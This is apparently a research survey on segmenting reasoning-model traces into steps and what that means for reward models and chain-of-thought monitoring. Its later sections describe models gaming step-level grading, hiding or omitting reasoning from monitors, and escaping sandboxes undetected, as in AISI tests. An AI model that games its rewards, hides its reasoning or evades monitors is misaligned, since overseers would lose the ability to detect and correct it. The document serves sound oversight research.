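Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces on mathematics, physics and chemistry, with two working independently on each trace. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.89 for the functions and 0.92 for the links, and values above 0.8 usually count as highly reliable. The annotators had helped create the scheme, so outsiders would probably agree less. A typical disagreement was over whether "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X" is reasoning or planning.

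These figures don't measure whether annotators agree on boundaries, because one researcher split every trace into spans and all the annotators labeled those same spans. If each annotator had split the traces independently, they might have disagreed about where the spans begin and end.

The paper compares this researcher's splits with a language model's. In 95.6% of the mismatches, one of them divided a sentence that the other left whole, and the language model did so nearly twice as often as the researcher. But no span could be longer than a sentence, so the two had to agree at sentence ends. In one example in the paper, the different splits led to much the same graph, so small disagreements about boundaries may matter little in a study of dependencies.

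### Directions for checking and changing course

The best evidence that activations match the functions people assign to steps comes from RISE, a method by Zhang and colleagues that uses the hidden state at each step's delimiter. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features, without labels, on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Then they had GPT-5 label each step as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other, and identified the features most active on each kind.

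The features for reflection clustered in activation space, as did those for backtracking, while those for other steps were scattered. Reflection and backtracking were easy to separate from the other steps but overlapped with each other. The model seems to have something like a general category of reconsidering its work, which a reader would divide into reflection and backtracking.

To test whether these features affect the reasoning, they averaged the ones specific to reflection into a single direction and changed its strength at the end of each step. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the model normally wrote 90.5 reflection steps per response. Weakening the direction reduced this to as few as 58.6, and strengthening it raised it to as many as 166.9. The direction was learned from mathematics, but it also changed the number of reflection steps on science and logic questions. On graduate-level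 science questions, for example, the number fell from 53 to 45 when the direction was weakened and rose to 63 when it was strengthened.

Because these are counts rather than shares of all steps, some of the extra reflection could come from responses having more steps of every kind. In one example the researchers show, strengthening the direction also made the response longer.

A bigger question is what the direction represents. The intervention acts on the final layer at the end of a step, so it might simply make "Wait" more likely. Another of their experiments suggests this. They found a direction that makes the model more confident, and applying it cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Fewer steps also began with "Wait" or "Alternatively", and more began with numbers.

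The result is still informative, since a model that writes "Wait" will usually go on to check something. At the start of a step, choosing the word may be nearly the same event as choosing the step's function. But RISE reads only one hidden state per step, so it can't show whether the model represents reflection throughout the step or only at its start.

### Do steps depend on what a reader would say they depend on?

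*ReasoningFlow* tested dependencies between steps more directly. It used Gemini models to apply its scheme to 1,260 traces from five language models, then compared the links with the attention-blocking scores from *Thought Anchors*, which measure how much hiding one step changes a model's predictions for a later one. If the model used its earlier steps as a reader would expect, the pairs with high scores should be the linked pairs.

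The scores did better than chance, but no better than linking each step to the few steps just before it. This held for both models tested, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, on mathematics and science problems. The scores' accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from the distance between steps, since nearby steps affect each other's wording more and are also more likely to be logically connected.

One weakness of this result is that Gemini, rather than people, marked the links. Against the hand-annotated traces, its F1 was 0.87 for functions but only 0.65 for links. Random errors would lower the results for both blocking and nearness, so they can't explain why blocking did no better, but a bias towards short links could. Gemini's instructions included a hint that the source of a link is usually close to its destination, with a few exceptions. If Gemini relied on that hint in unclear cases, it would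 have missed some distant links and made the nearest steps look like a better guess than they are.

To check whether annotation errors explained the mismatch, the researchers inspected 30 of the highest-scoring pairs that Gemini had not linked. Gemini had missed a link in 23% of them. In the rest, the two steps had either an indirect connection or none that a reader would recognise. So a large part of the mismatch is probably real, at least for this way of measuring influence.

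Other measures might do better than blocking, which records any change in the predicted tokens, including changes in phrasing that don't affect the argument. *ReasoningFlow* cites a study by Zhong, He and Mesgarani in which a probe trained on the differences between steps' hidden states recovered the logical links in artificial puzzles. Activations can therefore contain information about dependencies that blocking misses. It is unclear whether a probe would work as well on a reasoning model's longer, messier traces.

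The links also show what happens to errors. The researchers had a language model judge whether each reasoning span was correct, then followed the links from the incorrect ones. In traces from three reasoning models, 79.6% of the errors had no path to a final answer, 6.0% led to a right answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. In most of the harmless cases, the model either abandoned the approach containing the error or corrected the error a few steps later.

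The 14.4% of errors that led to a wrong answer is an average over six combinations of model and dataset, which range from 7.0% to 32.8%. The highest rate comes from GPT-oss on mathematics, where there were only 61 errors. Counting all 8,134 errors equally gives about 11%. The rate also depends on the annotator. For DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, GPT-5.1's annotations gave almost the same share of unused errors as Gemini's (89.7% against 89.3%), but only 1.1% of errors led to a wrong answer, compared with 7.0% under Gemini's. We can safely say that most errors go unused, but the exact share that leads to a wrong answer is much less certain.

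Many corrections are so small that the mistake and its correction fall in the same paragraph, so treating each paragraph as one step hides them. Models checked their work mid-solution 19.1 times per trace, but checked a complete answer only 6.1 times. When a mid-solution check explicitly corrected an earlier span, the share of correct spans rose from 64% to 84%.

### Sentences that can be removed

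A reader can also judge which steps an answer needs. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations contain this information. They used five reasoning models and two collections of mathematics problems, and kept only problems that a model solved with a trace but usually failed without one. They used rules to split the traces into sentences.

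Their definition of importance is based on removal. They cut each trace at the point where the model could already give the right answer, and took out any sentence that gave the answer away by itself. Then they looked for a small set of the remaining sentences that met two conditions. The model had to reach the right answer from that set in at least four of five attempts, and the shortened text had to be something the model might plausibly write. They measured plausibility with perplexity (PPL), which is higher when a text surprises the model more:

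attainability = 1 − [PPL(shortened) − PPL(full)] ÷ [PPL(answer alone) − PPL(full)]

If perplexity is 2 with the full trace, 12 when answering directly, and 4 with the shortened trace, the attainability is 1 − (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.8, which just passes.

To find the set, they used gradients to measure how strongly each sentence influences later ones. They first dropped sentences with little influence on the answer and labelled them "removable". They then tried to delete the others one at a time, weakest first, and labelled the ones they couldn't delete "important". They gave no label to the sentences they deleted in this second round. On the larger collection, the important sentences made up 23% to 28% of the text up to the cut.

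A probe then classified sentences as important or removable, using each sentence's activations averaged over its tokens. It was at least 80% accurate for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. A sentence's activations can't depend on later text, so this information is present before the model writes the steps that will use it. When the activations came from the sentence alone, without the problem or the earlier reasoning, accuracy on the larger collection fell to between 57% and 73%.

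Gemini 2.5 Pro was right at most 60% of the time, even when it could read the full text of the trace. Comparing it with the probes may overstate the gap between what the model computes and what a reader can see, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples and Gemini had none. ModernBERT, a small text model trained on the labels, came closer to the probes but still trailed them.

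Gemini's instructions also defined importance slightly differently from the experiment. Under them, a sentence was essential if a later sentence depended on it logically. The experiment counted a sentence as important only if, without it, the model failed to reach the answer or the remaining text became too implausible. In the short trace, "6 in binary is 110" is the logical basis for "So the leading digit needs only three bits", so Gemini should call it essential. The model could probably still get to 19 without it, which would make it removable. Some of the answers scored as Gemini's errors may therefore be correct about logic, and a person following the same instructions might have scored just as badly.

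Circularity is another concern about the labels, but not a serious one. Gradients come from inside the model, so a probe on activations might be predicting the gradients instead of the effect of removing a sentence. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by deleting sentences in random order, without using gradients, and training new probes on the resulting labels. These probes scored between 75% and 83%, nearly as well as before, while probes trained on random labels scored 50%.

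The random order also helps with another problem, which is that some labels are arbitrary. If two sentences state the same fact, either can be removed but not both, and the procedure will label whichever it tries first as removable. That label depends more on the procedure than on the sentence. But if most labels were arbitrary in this way, no probe could predict the labels from a random order so well.

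Even so, the accuracy is probably somewhat inflated. The researchers report each probe's best score during training, and they split the data by sentence, which could put neighbouring sentences from one trace in both the training and the test set. Removable sentences may come in runs, such as an abandoned calculation, so a probe could do well partly by recognising the passage. Probes trained on activations from an untrained network with random weights also beat chance, though they were much less accurate than probes trained on the real model's activations. Splitting the data by problem would prevent the overlap between training and test passages.

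Different models largely agree about which sentences matter. A probe trained on one model's activations could predict the labels from a second model's traces about as well as a probe trained on the second model's own activations. However, when a trained probe was moved from one model to another, its accuracy fell to between 50% and 70%, even after the researchers had fitted a mapping between the two sets of activations. The models may contain similar information in different forms, or the mapping may have lost the information the probe needed.

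A sentence's function is a poor guide to its importance. Stock phrases for planning, checking or computing correlated only weakly with the probe's predictions, as did a sentence's length and position. The researchers also tried to sort sentences by what they do, by deleting single sentences, paraphrasing them, replacing them with filler, or swapping in average activations from other contexts. A single change rarely affected the answer, because the rest of the trace compensated for it, and no useful categories emerged. In their samples, "Solve congruences." is removable, while "sqrt(3481) =?" is important, although a reader would probably say that both only announce what comes next.

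## What the choice of unit changes in supervision and monitoring

People who grade or monitor traces have to divide them into units, whether or not reasoning has natural ones. The choice of unit determines which words a training method rewards, and it can determine how early a monitor raises an alarm.

### How a process reward model scores steps

The simplest way to reward a reasoning model is to check its final answer, which gives every token in the trace the same credit. A process reward model gives more detailed feedback by scoring each step. It reads the problem and the trace up to the end of the step, then outputs the probability that the step is correct. To rank whole traces, researchers combine the step scores, often by multiplying them or taking the lowest.

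The best-known training data for such models is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 human labels for steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems. The researchers had trained the model to write one step per line, so the labellers never had to decide where a step ended. They marked each line positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. Choosing among 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, the resulting reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers.

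To see what the cut changes, take a trace of ten sentences with one mistake, in sentence 4. One grader treats each sentence as a step, and another cuts the trace into two steps of five sentences. Suppose the reward model gives 0.95 to any correct step and 0.10 to any step that contains a mistake:

| Score for the whole trace | Ten steps, no mistake | Two steps, no mistake | Ten steps, one mistake | Two steps, one mistake |
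|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Lowest | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

The lowest score doesn't depend on how the trace is divided into steps. The average makes the same mistake look minor in one case and serious in the other. The product penalises a trace just for having many steps. A flawless trace of 45 steps, each scored 0.95, would get 0.95⁴⁵, or about 0.10, the same as the two-step trace with a mistake.

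How the text is divided into steps matters more when the scores are used for training. If each sentence has 20 tokens, the ten-step grader penalises only the 20 tokens of sentence 4, while the two-step grader penalises 100 tokens, 80 of them in correct sentences. Under the PRM800K rule of stopping at the first mistake, the ten-step grader would also give three positive labels before the negative one, and the two-step grader would give none.

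When a larger step contains both a mistake in sentence 4 and its correction in sentence 5, a grader can reasonably accept the step. A grader who stops at the first mistake would instead mark down a trace that recovered. This matters for reasoning models because most of the errors that *ReasoningFlow* followed never reached a final answer. Larger steps also take less computation to label automatically. At eight continuations per step, as in AdaptiveStep, the ten-step version takes 80 continuations and the two-step version takes 16.

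### When blank lines give 174 steps

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, encountered the splitting problem while trying to shorten traces. Their method, RECAP, gives each step its own credit without a separate reward model. It uses a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to list which earlier steps each step needs, which only give it context, and which it repeats. RECAP then assigns the final answer a responsibility of 1 and passes this back along the links. If the answer draws on one needed step and one context step, and context links have half the weight, the two steps get 2/3 and 1/3. Each then passes its share to the steps it draws on.

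RECAP also measures how much each step raises or lowers the log probability of the correct answer. It combines the two measures into a weight wᵢ for step *i*, which averages roughly 1 over the tokens of a trace, and adjusts the training signal:

signal for step *i* = [(1 − β) + β wᵢ] × A

Here A is the signal every step would get if only the final answer counted, and β is 0.3. A step with a weight of zero still gets 70% of A, which limits the harm a badly placed boundary can do.

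Splitting at blank lines worked well for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which doesn't write long traces, and gave about 16 steps of about 77 tokens each. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size, the same method gave a median of 174 fragments per trace, with a median length of only 22 tokens. One trace had 447 fragments. The annotating model wrote about 18 tokens per step and could write at most 4,096, so it would reach that limit at around 230 steps. It failed on about 29% of traces.

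Zhou and colleagues fixed this by merging neighbouring short steps until a trace had no more than a set number. They compared three limits in short training runs:

| | At most 50 steps | At most 100 steps | At most 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | 155 | 86 | 73 |
| Usable annotations before training | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Accuracy after training | 61.4% | 59.6% | 59.0% |

They chose 50, which also trained fastest. But each run lasted only four training steps, and the 2.4-point gap amounts to around 12 of about 510 problems, which could easily be chance. The limits of 100 and 150 gave reasoning steps about as long as the other model's, but there is no sign in these figures that this length was special. The annotating model's output limit, rather than anything about the reasoning, ruled out the finest division into steps.

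Another of their experiments is better evidence that the steps are meaningful. They shuffled the responsibility scores within each trace, assigning the same scores to the wrong steps. Average accuracy for the Qwen model fell from 81.9% to 79.1%, and random scores gave 78.5%. So it helps to credit the right steps, at least when a step is a paragraph of about 77 tokens. But the experiment didn't vary the step boundaries, so sentences might have worked equally well.

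Some training methods don't need to choose a unit because they never score steps. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, a reward based on final answers gives all the attempts the same score, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Giving partial credit for good steps could help. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, instead put one complete correct solution into each group of attempts. On puzzles that require solving a chain of equations, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 99.3% with this method, up from 50.0% with the usual one, where it called every puzzle unanswerable. The method requires a known correct solution for every training problem, which the artificial puzzles supply. Such puzzles would also be useful for comparing ways to split reasoning into steps, because the program that builds each puzzle determines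 its true steps.

### Where to interrupt a model

The most direct comparison of splitting rules comes from a method that checks a model's confidence as it writes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Believe Your Model*, calculate the confidence of a step with N tokens as

C = −(1/20N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j)

where Pᵢ(j) is the probability of the *j*-th most likely token at position *i*, and *j* runs from 1 to 20. The minus sign can make this look like a measure of doubt, but it rises with confidence. When one token takes nearly all the probability, the other nineteen get almost none, and their logarithms are large negative numbers.

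At the end of each step, the method compares C with its running average over earlier steps. If C is below 80% of that average and below the previous step's value, the method forces the model to write "wait". For example, if the running average is 17, a C of 13 meets the first condition because it is about 76% of the average.

Yang and colleagues tried seven ways of deciding where a step ends, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and 64 attempts per question. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the third column averages scores on four mathematics competitions.

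| Where a step ends | GPQA-Diamond | Mathematics | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank line | 62.7 | 74.2 | 67.1 |
| Single line break | 61.4 | 73.4 | 66.0 |
| Every 1,024 tokens | 60.1 | 73.0 | 65.0 |
| High-entropy token | 57.4 | 72.4 | 63.1 |
| Every 256 tokens | 56.7 | 73.3 | 63.0 |
| Every 512 tokens | 56.3 | 73.3 | 62.7 |
| Every 2,048 tokens | 57.1 | 72.0 | 62.7 |

Blank lines rank first in both columns, but most of the overall gap comes from the science questions, which make up 198 of the 318. In mathematics, blank lines beat 256-token windows by less than a point.

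The science result seems to depend on where the cuts fall, not only on step length. In a separate run on those questions, blank-line steps averaged about 310 tokens, not far from the 256-token windows, yet the two rules differ by six points. The most likely reason is that the method also writes "wait" at the cut. "Wait" is a normal way to begin a paragraph after a blank line, but after exactly 256 tokens it will usually land in the middle of a sentence or formula, as it will at many high-entropy tokens. The experiment may therefore show where a model can be interrupted without much harm, and provide little evidence about where its confidence is best measured. Measuring confidence at one set of places and interrupting only at blank lines would separate the two.

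The high-entropy rule produced very short steps at first, so the researchers required at least 200 tokens per step. This minimum also put the rule at a disadvantage, because many of the decision points it found could not end a step.

Steps separated by blank lines also vary widely in length across these studies. Their median length is 22 tokens in one DeepSeek model's traces, and their average length is 310 tokens in another's on science questions. A threshold tuned on one model can't safely be reused on another just because both use blank lines.

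### When grading changes the text

So far the traces have stayed the same while researchers changed how they were divided into steps. During training, however, a model can change how it writes its traces to suit the division. Under the product rule in the first table, a flawless ten-sentence trace scores 0.60 with each sentence on its own line and 0.90 in two paragraphs. A model trained on that score could raise it by deleting line breaks, without reasoning any better. If the step scores were averaged instead, the model could dilute a mistake by adding trivial correct lines such as "20 is a number."

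Graders could remove these particular incentives by using the lowest score. The more general problem is that a model rewarded for steps that look right may learn to make its steps look right. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI, notes in an issue brief that step-by-step supervision might improve safety but may require training on the trace, which could make the trace less useful for monitoring. The Forum leaves open whether this trade-off would be worthwhile.

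### Evidence spread over many sentences

A monitor checks an AI system for undesirable behavior. The monitor is often another language model that reads the system's actions, its trace or both, but it can also be a probe on the system's activations.

A monitor that judges each sentence separately can miss evidence that builds up slowly, as the effect of misleading hints did in *Thought Branches*. Suppose 1% of traces are biased, and each sentence in a biased trace is 1.1 times as likely to appear there as in an unbiased one. After reading one sentence, the monitor should raise its estimate that the trace is biased from 1% to 1.1%. If it starts afresh at every sentence, its estimate will stay near 1.1%. Combining the evidence from 50 sentences multiplies the odds by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, which should raise the estimate to 54%.

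Larger units would help only partly. With ten sentences per unit, each unit has a factor of about 2.6, which still raises the estimate to just 2.6% if the monitor discards the evidence from the previous unit. Carrying that evidence forward helps more. However, the calculation assumes that every sentence adds new evidence. Reasoning models repeat themselves a lot, so simply multiplying the factors would make the monitor's estimates overconfident.

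A language model that reads the whole trace can in principle combine the evidence without any segmentation. It may still miss fifty faint hints, and no single sentence reveals the bias.

### Scoring every token or every step

A probe can score every token with very little extra computation, because the model has already calculated the activations. Someone then has to combine thousands of scores into one decision.

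A monitor that raises an alarm whenever any single token scores high produces too many false alarms. Traces in *Thought Anchors* average 4,208 tokens. If each innocent token had an independent 0.1% chance of setting off the alarm, 98.5% of innocent traces of that length would set it off. If the monitor instead scored 144 sentences, each with the same 0.1% chance, 13% of innocent traces would. A token-level monitor therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a sentence-level one.

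Averaging over a sentence reduces noise, but it also dilutes a brief signal. Suppose a signal of strength *s* appears in *m* of the *n* tokens in a sentence, and every token has independent noise of size σ. The average contains a signal of *ms/n* and noise of σ/√n, so the ratio of signal to noise is

(m/√n) × (s/σ)

For a single token, the ratio is s/σ. Averaging improves on it only if *m* is greater than √n, which for a sentence of 29 tokens means at least six. Averaging over that sentence would make a signal in one token, such as the moment when a model picks a password to steal, about five times harder to detect. If the signal were present in every token, it would become about five times easier to detect, though the gain would be somewhat smaller in practice because the noise in neighbouring tokens is probably correlated.

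Sentence boundaries can also split a signal. If a 29-token signal starts halfway through one sentence and ends halfway through the next, each sentence's average contains only half of it. A running average over the last 29 tokens, updated at every token, would catch the signal wherever it started. This seems clearly better for detection than scoring sentences, and using several lengths at once would cover both brief and long signals. Each extra length adds chances for a false alarm, so the thresholds would have to rise a little. The detector in *ROM* worked much better with a memory of earlier tokens, which also supports using a running average.

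Steps are still useful for explaining an alarm to a person, who needs a sentence or paragraph to read, and can also be useful for stopping a model cleanly. But a monitor that waits for the end of a step loses time. If the model is an agent that can run commands, the monitor has to act before the next command runs, whether or not the paragraph has ended.

Averaging a probe's scores over a trace also hides how they change, which one reading per step is enough to show. A score that stays at 0.5 has the same average as one that climbs steadily from 0 to 1, but only the second suggests that the model came to a decision while reasoning.

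### Decisions that come before the text

A monitor that reads only text depends on the model writing down its decision before acting on it. Suppose an agent's activations first encode a decision to delete a file at token 500, the trace first mentions deletion at token 3,000, and the agent runs the command at token 3,100. A good probe could flag the decision 2,500 tokens before any sign of it appeared in the text. Splitting the text into smaller steps would not let a text-only monitor detect it that early.

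Researchers sometimes call reasoning "performative" when the text treats a question as open after the model has settled it, and call steps "decorative" when they have no effect on the answer. A step can be performative without being decorative. For example, a model may have settled on 19 before it writes "the other four need 16", but deleting that sentence might still disrupt the model's reasoning and change what it writes next.

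Researchers can measure how far the text lags behind the activations by comparing the answer decoded from the activations with the answer a reader could infer from the text so far. The choice of unit can bias this comparison. In the short trace about 66666, averaging the activations over "The answer is 19." includes the tokens of the answer itself. A probe on that average would make the answer seem decodable from the start of the sentence, when it might be decodable only at the end. A fair test would use the activations just before the first token of each step. Step size also limits how precisely a decision can be timed. With 16 equal steps, the time is uncertain by about 6% of the trace, and with two equal steps, by half.

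The step measure in RECAP gives a rough version of such a record by tracking the log probability of the correct answer after every step. Zhou and colleagues found that a typical step changed this log probability by about half a nat per answer token, multiplying or dividing each token's probability by about 1.6. In both models, roughly half of the steps lowered it. If a model had usually settled on the correct answer early, most later steps would have barely changed its log probability.

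That doesn't look like an answer fixed at the outset, but the measure could miss one. It places the answer straight after the step, without a phrase such as "the answer is", so a bare number may be unlikely after a step that ends mid-derivation simply because of the wording. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, and the traces include failed attempts in which the model may have settled on a wrong one.

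Decorative reasoning can also be looked for in the links between steps. In traces from the Qwen model after ordinary reinforcement learning, 20% to 25% of steps had no path to the final answer, depending on which language model identified the links. After RECAP training, the share was under 6%. These "dead ends" are decorative only in the sense that a reader wouldn't need them. An abandoned attempt may have led the model to try something else, and a graph of logical dependencies would not record that.

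A monitor should also read some dead ends. If a model considers cheating and then decides against it, that passage doesn't lead to the answer, so a filter that kept only the steps supporting the answer would remove it.

### Whether traces will stay readable

All of this assumes that a model writes its reasoning down. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

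The clearest change is that models can solve harder problems without a written reasoning trace. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the models took.

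A model that can do this much silently could leave out an important part of its reasoning, and no way of dividing the trace into steps would recover it. AISI also told models to omit particular content from their traces. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models leave things out without being told to.

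A monitor that judges steps one at a time can easily miss an omission, because every remaining step may be fine. If the short trace about 66666 went from "the total is 5 × 4 = 20" straight to "The answer is 19.", the gap would be obvious to anyone reading both sentences together. A monitor that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones would therefore have a better chance of catching the omission than one that looks for suspicious sentences. It would have to allow many harmless jumps, since models often skip obvious steps.

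Monitoring only a model's actions is not a safe fallback. AISI had models try to escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version, tested with its safeguards turned off, refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes happened in about 16% of them. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complex actions.

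Traces still have value. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a conference paper that compares several kinds of monitoring test, found that monitors did better when they read the trace than when they read only actions, and that the leading models it tested were generally but not perfectly monitorable. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at controlling what they write in their traces when asked to. By November 2026, the company was less optimistic. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that better base models reason better without a trace, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI's researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect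 traces to become harder to monitor as models improve.

Supervision could make monitoring even harder. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, while methods like RECAP reward models for writing less. On a shared set of problems, traces averaged about four steps after RECAP, compared with about nine after ordinary reinforcement learning. A monitor loses little if the missing steps were only repetition. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy and length, so it is unclear whether the shorter traces are harder to monitor.
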